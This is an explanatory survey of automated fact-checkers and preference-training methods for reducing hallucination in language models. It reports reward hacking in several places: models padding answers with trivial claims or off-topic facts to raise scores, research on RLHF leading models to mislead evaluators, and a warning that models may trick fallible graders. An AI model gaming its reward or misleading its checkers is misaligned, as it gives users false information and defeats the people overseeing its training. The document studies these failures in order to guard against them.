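# Automated alternatives to human feedback for reducing hallucination in language models, and how well they hold up

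## What hallucination is and why human checking does not scale

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next from patterns in a very large body of writing. Their output reads fluently whether or not it is true, and researchers call a fluent statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination. A model that gets more answers right does not necessarily hallucinate less. In *All evaluations*, a set of rankings by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on a test of factual knowledge, at 79%, but two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, meaning they seldom guess when they lack the right answer.

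Developers have long relied on human judgement to train unwanted behaviour out of language models. This works poorly for hallucination because people overlook false statements, often like the answers that contain them, and can read only a small fraction of what a model produces. Researchers have therefore built automated substitutes. Some compare an answer with documents, some use a second language model as a grader, and others look for signs of uncertainty in the model itself or reward it for answering "I don't know".

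### Kinds of hallucination

A factual hallucination conflicts with the world. One example in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) is the claim that a "Parisian Tiger" was hunted to extinction in 1885, when no such animal existed. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with a text the user supplied. An example is a summary saying that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the agency approved it in 2019.

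An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", the answer is right about the world but unfaithful to the text. A checker (any automated system that judges whether a model's output is correct) would pass the answer if it consulted the web and fail it if it consulted the document.

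Bang and colleagues would also narrow the term. In their view, an answer is a hallucination only if it departs from the input or from the model's training data. A model whose data ended in September 2023 and that still names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host is therefore out of date but not hallucinating. They draw this distinction because the remedies differ. Declining to answer prevents fabrication but adds no knowledge, whereas looking things up does add it. But outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia. Checkers that consult documents or the web avoid this problem by counting any claim that the evidence does not support as a hallucination.

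Errors also differ in their cause. Some are guesses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is asked several times for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, depending only on the random numbers used to generate the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that giving credit only for right answers encourages such guessing. Other errors are false beliefs the model has learned. A model that has learned the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains may repeat it every time, so asking again will reveal guesses but not this kind of error.

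### How people's preferences become a training signal

The standard way of using human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline:

1. Developers take a model that has already learned to follow instructions from example answers.
2. The model generates two or more answers to each of many prompts.
3. People score the answers or rank them against each other. Rankings are easier to collect, according to *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods.
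4. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer.
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the original model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The score is the reward.

Developers use a reward model because asking a person to judge every answer would cost too much. The policy therefore learns from a prediction of hurried raters' approval, which is two steps removed from the correctness developers want.

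### What raters miss and what they like

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much errors affect people's overall preferences. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 outputs from 1 to 5, and another marked the same outputs for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request contained lowered it much less.

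The researchers then instructed models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own more careful ones. Crowdworkers generally found too few factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Perceived assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Better answers may sound more assured, so this correlation alone does not show that a confident tone raises ratings. Together with the missed errors, however, it suggests that a policy can get higher ratings by sounding confident.

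Length also confounds raters' judgements, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF turns a slight lean toward long answers in the preference data into a dramatic one. Longer answers also tend to be less accurate, which *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes mainly to models running out of facts and adding speculative detail. Correcting for length creates another problem, because people sometimes have good reason to want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that two methods that weaken the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where a longer answer was warranted.

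Ordinary users have similar preferences. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a controlled study of answers that a system had composed from retrieved documents, many participants trusted the objectively worse answer more when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Having the model explain itself does not reliably help either. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made users rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, although showing sources reduced reliance on the incorrect ones.

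It is less clear whether RLHF actively teaches models to mislead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave paid evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. The evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers before RLHF, depending on the setup, and 65% to 70% afterwards, though the model had become hardly more accurate. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults in the training. The reward model never saw the passage, and the policy saw so little of it that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they restored the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the policy no longer gained reward at the expense of truth.

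Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on approval creates some incentive to mislead. But the reported jump is weak evidence about RLHF as companies practise it. The starting figures are more reliable because they do not depend on the disputed training run. Experienced readers who were offered a bonus for being right accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers when they had three minutes for each.

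### Choosing a known falsehood

Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, tested whether raters favour the truth when they are told in advance what is false and don't have to spot the errors themselves. They ran four experiments with 300 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker compared five pairs of ChatGPT responses.

Two of the experiments were about recent events that the model had no information about. One response in each pair admitted to not knowing, and the other gave a confident answer that the instructions described as false. In the first experiment, workers preferred the false answer in 69.6% of 355 comparisons. In the second, they also had to judge whether a sentence from their chosen response was true, and had to wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They still preferred the false answer in 68.25% of 400 comparisons.

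The remaining experiments compared a plain response with one that underlined true sentences and struck out false ones in grey. Participants chose the plain version 60.1% of the time, and 51% of the time when they had to verify a sentence afterwards. This result is easier to explain away, because several participants found the plain text neater.

The preference for falsehood over "I don't know" is harder to dismiss, though the setting was artificial. Workers earned 50 cents for judging prepared answers to questions they had not asked, and someone with a medical worry might choose differently. In their feedback, the same workers rated accurate information as more important than having an answer. But RLHF raters do roughly the same task when they are paid to compare two answers to somebody else's question. If that task leads people to prefer confident falsehoods, the training data may well reflect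 that preference.

### The price of checking properly

Careful human checking is possible for small samples. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check model-written biographies against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged 110 to 155 words, depending on the model, and contained 26 to 41 separate facts. When two freelancers labelled the same material, they agreed 88% to 96% of the time. Checking each biography cost about $4, so checking the 6,500 biographies in the researchers' larger comparison of models would have cost about $26,000.

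Training uses answers much faster than that. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study led by Meta (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts to build one set of training pairs. Checking them by hand at $4 an answer would have cost around $160,000. That cost would recur, because a model that changes during training keeps producing new claims that nobody has checked.

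### Three jobs for a checker

An automated checker can flag an error in a finished answer so that a person can correct the answer or software can withhold it. It can also score several answers and select the highest-scoring one. Or it can supply the reward during training, where its scores determine what the model learns to do.

A checker that flags errors well may still be a poor source of reward. Suppose it wrongly accepts one false answer in fifty (a false positive). It catches the other 49, which makes it very useful for flagging errors. But if it has to choose among ten answers that are all false, and its mistakes are independent, there is about an 18% chance that it accepts at least one. In training, the false positive rate can rise above one in fifty. The policy produces thousands of answers, and those the checker accepts earn reward whether or not they are true. The algorithm then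 makes answers like the accepted false ones more common, at least where the checker's mistake depends on something the policy can learn to produce.

Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. How much reward hacking is possible depends partly on the training method, and research on factuality mostly uses two methods.

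Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. It uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference to keep the trained model from drifting too far, and it needs no separate reward model. When a checker picks the pairs, it does so before training begins, so the model cannot find new ways to exploit the checker during training. The model can still learn incidental patterns in the selected pairs. Chen and colleagues noticed that the more factual answers tended to be shorter, which would have trained the model to be brief, so they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than about 10%.

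Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores answers during training. The model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an "advantage". In the version Chen and colleagues used, this is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Say the reward is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the checker finds supported, and the policy writes four answers:

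| Answer | Supported claims | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| B | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| C | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| D | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | +0.25 |

The average is 0.75, so training reinforces only D, a single correct sentence, and discourages A, which contains fourteen true facts. The checker made no mistakes, but precision doesn't measure how much correct information an answer gives, so the policy shifts toward shorter answers with fewer facts.

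Chen and colleagues ran into this problem in practice, as answers grew shorter and less detailed. Adding a reward for detail can be exploited too. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was identified him as an immigration attorney, then filled the answer with correct facts about immigration law rather than about him. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns more generally that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because a successful attempt earns a high reward.

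### The work that remains for people

These methods judge each answer automatically, but people still do much of the surrounding work, such as writing the criteria. Min and colleagues had to choose Wikipedia as the authority and decide to weight every fact equally. When a language model supplies the preferences, people usually write the principles it applies.

People also label the examples that developers use to train or test a checker. The automated version of FActScore comes within two percentage points of the human scores, but researchers could measure that gap only because freelancers had already labelled the biographies by hand.

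Auditing an automated checker also takes human work. OpenAI asked people to assess claims that its automated grader had extracted from ChatGPT answers, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. The company inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did. If so, agreement with human raters is too crude a test of a checker, and somebody has to investigate the disputed claims one by one. Auditing once before training is not enough, because the policy's answers change as it learns. The Leon Wildes answer would have scored well on precision and detail, and it took a person reading it to notice that it barely addressed the question.

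## Checking each claim against documents

The freelancers who checked biographies for FActScore followed a fixed routine, and software can now carry out every step of it. Min and colleagues automated the routine in the same study, and most later fact-checkers keep its outline:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, which are single statements that a checker can assess alone.
2. In some versions, the model drops whatever nobody could check, such as opinions and advice.
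3. A search tool retrieves evidence for each claim from Wikipedia, the web or a document the user supplied.
4. A judge model (a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output) compares each claim with its evidence and gives a verdict.
5. A formula turns the verdicts into a score.

Splitting sentences into individual facts is useful because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported facts, as 40% of those in ChatGPT's biographies did. Retrieval matters even more. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the facts in biographies written by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. ChatGPT accepted 82% of the facts without looking anything up and 48% when given passages from Wikipedia, while human checkers accepted 42.5%.

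### A worked example

Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist: "Tomas Ellery was a Welsh botanist, born in Swansea in 1871. He described nine species of moss and taught at Cardiff. His notebooks are a delight."

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ellery was Welsh | Wikipedia agrees | Supported |
| Ellery was a botanist | Wikipedia agrees | Supported |
| Ellery was born in Swansea | Wikipedia agrees | Supported |
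| Ellery was born in 1871 | Wikipedia gives 1874 | Contradicted |
| Ellery described nine species of moss | Nothing either way | No evidence |
| Ellery taught at Cardiff | Only a university website mentions it | Supported, if the checker searches the web |
| Ellery's notebooks are a delight | None possible | Opinion |

The same biography can get different scores depending on which sources the checker searches and which claims it counts. A checker that consults only Wikipedia and counts all seven claims finds three supported, for a score of 43%. If it also searches the web, it finds the Cardiff post and the score rises to 57%. If it also leaves out the opinion, four of six claims are supported and the score is 67%.

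### From FActScore to VeriScore

The three scores for Ellery roughly follow the history of the method. FActScore uses Wikipedia and counts every claim. If an answer contains T claims and the source supports S of them, its score is factual precision:

P = S / T

A model's FActScore is the average of P over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not lower the score. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, but answers about contested topics would not.

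The automated scores closely match human scores partly because errors cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a weaker model combined with a second statistical test, but most of its mistakes were in accepting unsupported facts, which raised its overall scores. The combination made more mistakes, but they were split evenly between accepting unsupported facts and rejecting supported ones, so its overall scores were closer to the human ones for two of the three models tested.

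SAFE, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards claims it judges irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five searches for each remaining claim. It also added a measure of recall, meaning how much of what the answer should contain is actually there:

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

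K is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. F1@K is high only when precision and recall are both high.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, kept this formula but applied it only to verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it. The model that extracts the claims reads each sentence with its neighbours, so it can replace "he" or "the film" with a name. VeriScore then runs one search per claim and reads up to ten results. In 93% of 360 comparisons, human raters preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's.

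Recall remains the weak part of the formula. Measuring it properly would take a list of everything a good answer should include, and most open questions have no such list, so the formula uses a number, K, instead. The Ellery biography scores 0.80 with K set at 4 and 0.57 with K set at 8. A count also can't show that something important is missing. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate account of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it.

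Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared, so a model's score depends partly on its competitors. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead describes K as the median number of supported claims, which sets a lower threshold. The formula also favours longer answers. Of two versions of GPT-3.5 that Song and colleagues tested, one averaged about 9 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while the other averaged about 16 and scored 56.0.

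*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) comes closer to measuring real recall. It extracts key points from source documents, independently of the answer, and finds about ten vital ones per open-ended question. These can be used to identify which vital points an answer leaves out, though the result depends on the choice of documents.

### SAFE against human annotators

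SAFE became widely known for supposedly outperforming people at fact-checking. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, it agreed with human annotators on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts, and it was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking* reported that SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as human annotation.

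If the sample was typical, and both sides were right whenever they agreed, SAFE judged about 93% of the facts correctly and the annotators at most 79%. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. Song and colleagues point out that Google tested SAFE only on the FActScore biographies, whose annotators had to rely on preset Wikipedia pages while SAFE could search the web. Some of the disagreements must therefore come from the difference in sources.

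*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* removed that difference in 2025 by giving three annotators full access to the internet. They checked 786 facts from biographies, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The study also tested a new checker that consults Wikipedia first, then runs one web search for any fact still unsupported.

| Checker | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
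|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | under 1 minute |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| Wikipedia first, then one search | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

Here SAFE costs about an eighth of the $4 that Min and colleagues paid for each human check, a smaller saving than the press reports suggested.

### Supported, contradicted or no evidence

Most of these scores divide claims into supported and unsupported, but a claim can be unsupported for two reasons. The evidence may contradict it, as with Ellery's year of birth, in which case the claim is very probably wrong. Or the search may find nothing decisive, as with the nine species of moss, in which case the claim may be made up or may be true but obscure.

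In a study by Song and colleagues, people checked 320 claims against search results and labeled 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. VeriScore merges the contradicted and inconclusive groups because contradictions were rare and models did worse when choosing among three verdicts.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, kept them apart. Professional annotators checked claims from model answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Of the 1,738 claims that could be judged true or false, they found 929 supported, 250 refuted and 559 without enough evidence. The same labels give very different scores depending on the rule:

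| Rule | Song and colleagues | Niwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims as a share of all checkable claims | 55% | 53% |
| Supported claims as a share of those with a decisive verdict | 95% | 79% |
| Claims that no evidence contradicts | 97% | 86% |

The two sets of answers look about equally factual under the first rule, but the Japanese set has roughly four times the error rate under the second. Part of that gap may come from the annotation, since Niwa and colleagues let one annotator's decisive verdict override "not enough evidence" from the others. Still, a hallucination rate means little unless readers know how it treats claims without evidence.

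Choosing the right verdict is also harder for a machine than detecting that a claim has a problem. *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal answers, assigns each claim one of four verdicts. Two law-trained annotators gave the same verdict on 88.5% of the claims they labelled. The automated checker matched their verdict on only 45.8% of the 131 claims where they agreed. It often detected that a claim lacked proper support but chose the wrong verdict.

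### How accurate checkers are now

When most claims are true, a checker can usually agree with people and still miss most of the errors. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 5,020 sentences from model answers. In one test, GPT-4o-mini judged each sentence using ten search results and was right 79% of the time. It accepted 95% of the supported sentences but rejected only 16% of the unsupported ones.

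Balanced accuracy averages those two rates, which gives 55% here, compared with 50% for a checker that accepts everything. Across this collection and two sets of scientific answers, SAFE averaged 53.5%. VeriScore averaged between 58% and 65%, depending on which of five models ran it, and ElementCheck between 65% and 70%. The ranking deserves some caution because ElementCheck is the researchers' own system and they ran SAFE only with GPT-4o-mini, a small and dated model. With the newer GPT-5.1, ElementCheck rejected 80% of the unsupported sentences but still rejected a third of the supported ones.

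Long research reports are even harder to check because they combine findings from many papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested several checkers on such reports, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. SAFE was right on 56% of claims and VeriScore on 53%. VeriScore accepted only 37% of the supported claims, because the evidence seldom fits in one search snippet.

The researchers' own agent reads retrieved documents, asks follow-up questions about their details and searches again if it needs more evidence. It reached 83% accuracy at $1.16 per claim, and 87% when it ran on GPT-5. These figures may be somewhat high, because experts had revised the benchmark's labels after reviewing proposals from the same agent. On two outside datasets, its initial accuracy was 82% and 85%, which suggests most of the improvement is real.

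Human verdicts were not fully reliable on this material either. Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims to check and hid among them test claims with known answers, most of them deliberately falsified. Working alone in their own fields, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing the agents' verdicts and evidence, they judged 90.9% correctly.

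Judging a claim is easier when the relevant passage is already available. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) paired clinical claims with verbatim quotes. A judge model agreed with one annotator on 91% of 70 pairs and with the other on 89%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 91%. Models still make many errors that such checkers could catch. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 ranking of models that summarized a document they were given, in which the latest models from four large developers, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates from 6.5% to 19.2%.

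### Faults in splitting and context

Models now split text into claims quite faithfully. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. They found one claim that misstated the original answer and three others that the extraction had missed.

Deciding how finely to split an answer into claims is harder. On the same collection of answers, Wang and colleagues counted an average of 94 claims per answer with SAFE and 34 with VeriScore, so one error lowers precision by about one percentage point under SAFE and three under VeriScore. Fine splitting can also count one correct description as several correct claims. In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE extracted from a single description that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best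 in the world.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose its main point. One answer stated that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation would not show that the victory strengthened the reputation.

Other claims lose the context needed to check them. For example, a judge cannot check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without information about which film it refers to. In the hand check of 410 claims, 13 (3.2%) had this problem. Giving the judge more text may not help. All four open models that Niwa and colleagues tested became less accurate when they were also given the question and the full answer.

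ElementCheck instead checks simple sentences whole and breaks up only complicated ones, keeping the full sentence as context. On 2,468 sentences covered by both methods, its balanced accuracy with three possible verdicts was 57%, compared with 52% for VeriScore. With two possible verdicts, both scored about 74%. Keeping sentences intact therefore seems to help mainly in distinguishing false claims from those that lack evidence.

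### Missing and unreliable sources

A checker rejects a true claim if the document it consults lacks the evidence. For example, FActScore rejects a correct statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the Wikipedia page for the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't name the director, even though the film's own page would confirm the statement. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* attributes FActScore's agreement of only 70% with annotators mainly to such gaps.

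Retrieving more text is a poor way to catch more unsupported sentences. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini caught 16% of them when given ten search results, but 11% when given twenty. Replacing search snippets with passages from full web pages lowered the share to 9%. They suggest that the extra material distracted the model. A second search aimed only at the doubtful parts of a sentence raised the share to 52%.

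The sources may be wrong or out of date. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from the search-based service PerplexityAI and traced one to a Wikipedia article that contradicted itself about an award. Outdated information is a larger problem for current topics. The answers to 46% of the questions Niwa and colleagues used could change, for example when a company alters its policy, so they dated every verdict. They also limited evidence to 1,397 vetted web domains. The gap between the best and worst models still tripled when the models had to pick the right source themselves instead of reading a supplied passage.

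### Trivial and repeated claims

A checker can judge every claim correctly and still give a high score to an uninformative answer. Suppose the Ellery biography also included the claims that Ellery was a person, was a scientist, worked as a scientist and had a career in science. Precision would rise from four in six to eight in ten. With K at 8, F1@K would rise from 0.57 to 0.89, because the recall term counts the padding as extra detail.

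Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to write biographies that either stated obvious facts about their subject or kept rephrasing a few easy ones. Ordinary biographies scored 54% on FActScore, while those that stated obvious facts scored 83%. Even GPT-2, a small model with little information about most people, scored 82% by stating obvious facts. This weakness matters in practice because developers already train models on such scores.

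Their repair, Core, selects claims after the splitting step and before the verdicts. It starts from a list H of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A model then estimates how likely each claim c is given that list, and the claim's weight is

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

Surprising claims get a lot of weight, and claims that follow from the list get almost none. Core then chooses the claims with the greatest total weight, provided that none implies another. The chosen claims must also follow from the original text, which guards against bad splitting. In the padded Ellery biography, Core would discard "was a person" as obvious and keep "was a botanist" in place of the three vaguer statements about science, which would return the score to four in six.

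| Score | Ordinary biographies | Obvious facts | Repeated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 54% | 83% | 78% |
| FActScore with Core | 50% | 36% | 22% |
| SAFE | 62% | 85% | 81% |
| SAFE with Core | 61% | 30% | 15% |

Core removed the advantage of padding in every subject Jiang and colleagues tested. It lowered the scores of ordinary biographies only slightly, but ordinary medical answers fell from 83% to 71% under SAFE. Core also relies on other models to identify which claims are surprising and which imply others, and those models make mistakes.

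Claims can be distinct and informative but still irrelevant. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) removed irrelevant claims before scoring in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. SAFE's relevance check was meant to remove such claims, but Song and colleagues dropped it because it also removed claims worth checking. Core can include a relevance test too, though it would rely on the same kind of model judgement.

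Weighting every claim equally also understates serious errors. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* used a model to falsify the most important fact in each answer. Open-ended answers contained about 29 claims on average, so an error that ruins an answer would lower its precision by only about three points. Niwa and colleagues found that only a quarter of the claims in their collection directly answered the question, and all six models they tested were less accurate on those claims than on the supplementary ones.

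## AI-made preferences in place of human ones

Once software can score an answer's factual precision, it can also take over from the human rater who chooses the better of two answers. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A fact-checker scores each answer by checking its claims.
3. Software pairs a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one and labels the first as preferred.
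4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

For the invented botanist Tomas Ellery, a checker that consults Wikipedia might produce this pair:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tomas Ellery was a Welsh botanist, born in Swansea in 1874." | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | Preferred |
| "Tomas Ellery was a Welsh botanist, born in Swansea in 1871. He described nine species of moss." | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | Rejected |

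DPO compares how far training has moved the probability of each answer. Let π(w) and π(l) be the probabilities that the model gives the preferred and rejected answers, and π₀(w) and π₀(l) the probabilities under the frozen copy of the starting model. Then

m = log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))

loss = −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The number β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. At first m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, m rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63.

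The formula has no term for truth, so a model can lower the loss by learning any consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers. In this pair, the preferred answer is also about a third shorter.

### FactTune

This line of work began with *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). Its method, FactTune, needs no human labels. The researchers trained small versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, to write biographies and answer medical questions. For the biographies, the model wrote ten answers about each of 296 people. The researchers used every pair of answers except ties, up to 45 pairs per person.

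One variant of FactTune scores answers with FActScore, using Wikipedia as the reference. The other uses the model's own confidence and needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that fall in the largest group of matching answers. This measures how consistent the answers are, so a false claim can score well if the model consistently gives an answer that differs from the claim.

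The researchers tested both variants on people and medical conditions that were not in the training data. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with average numbers of facts per answer:

| Model | Biographies: correct / false facts | Share correct | Medical answers: correct / false facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to imitate sample answers | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
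| Meta's RLHF-trained chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| FactTune with references | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| FactTune with own confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

The reference variant stated fewer false facts and more correct ones than the model that only imitated sample answers. The confidence variant also stated fewer false facts, but slightly fewer correct ones too. Gains were smaller when training started from the chat version, whose biographies went from 74.8% correct to 83.1% with the reference variant and 81.2% with the confidence variant.

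Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to measure the results, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. To test this, they paid people to check answers from the older Llama 1 against Wikipedia. These checkers found that the reference variant raised accuracy from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical answers. FActScore showed about the same gain on biographies but a larger one on medical answers, from 53% to 81%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be real, at least for short answers on two narrow subjects.

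The training also changed the writing style. GPT-4 rated the reference variant's answers as less conversational in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama 1, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. Some factual errors remained, such as a sample biography of Greta Gerwig that said she was nominated for Best Actress for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in.

### Why better training text can make a model worse

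FactTune picks its preferred answers from the model's own output, so they can only be as good as the model's best attempt. But Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training on more accurate answers from elsewhere can make a model less accurate.

They gave Llama 2 retrieved documents while it wrote biographies, which raised its FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the same model, without documents, either on these better biographies or on ones it had written from memory:

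| Training | FActScore | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| Imitating biographies written from memory | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| Imitating biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| DPO, with FActScore choosing between biographies written from memory | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring biographies written with documents to those written from memory | 23.5% | 34.9 |

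Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to training on facts the model had not already learned. Repeating a fact it has already stored trains the model to recall, whereas repeating a new one trains it to state a precise detail without any stored information to support it. The model may then do the same for other unfamiliar subjects.

Another possible explanation for the DPO result is that the model learned to copy the style of the preferred biographies rather than their accuracy, since all of them were written with documents and all the rejected ones without. However, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) supports the role of unfamiliar facts with a controlled study that varied the share of training examples containing new facts. Models learned these examples more slowly than familiar ones, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned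 them.

Research summarized in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the effect spreads because a trained model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the ones it learned for unfamiliar training examples. Names from newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts.

### Why ordinary preferences favour long, less factual answers

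*FLAME* also examines preference training for general helpfulness. Lin and colleagues first trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human-written answers, then had that model rate its own answers and used the ratings to train it further with DPO. The model's answers after DPO won 73% of comparisons against its earlier ones, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. They were also 64% longer on general instructions and 22% longer on biographies. The average biography gained 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 false ones.

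A single score for overall quality rewards detail but may depend little on whether the detail is true. The model therefore learns to keep writing after it has stated the facts it is most likely to get right. The number of false facts per answer rose on all three test sets, including one where precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6%.

People's preferences can have the same problem. In comparisons of clinical answers, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers tended to be longer and to score lower on the safety-critical parts of a grading rubric.

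FLAME handles factual requests differently from others. A model first decides whether each instruction needs a factual answer, as a request for a brief history of coffee does and a request for a story about a pig on the moon does not. In the imitation stage, the model learns from human-written answers to non-factual requests but from its own answers to factual ones, which avoids introducing unfamiliar facts. In the DPO stage, it trains on the usual helpfulness pairs plus extra pairs for factual requests. To make each extra pair, a fact-checker with access to documents picks the most and least factual of several answers, and the researchers discard the pair if its answers differ too much in helpfulness.

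The full method raised the biography FActScore from 42.3% to 47.9% compared with ordinary training, and its answers won 51.2% of helpfulness comparisons. Using only factuality pairs in the DPO stage lowered that win rate to 40.8%. The full method's improvement in factuality was modest in absolute terms, since the average biography still contained 28.5 false facts, down from 35.0.

### FENCE and written feedback

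Correcting a model's answers before training it on them would provide better examples, but the corrections might introduce facts unfamiliar to the model. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this with FENCE, a checker that gives written explanations for its verdicts.

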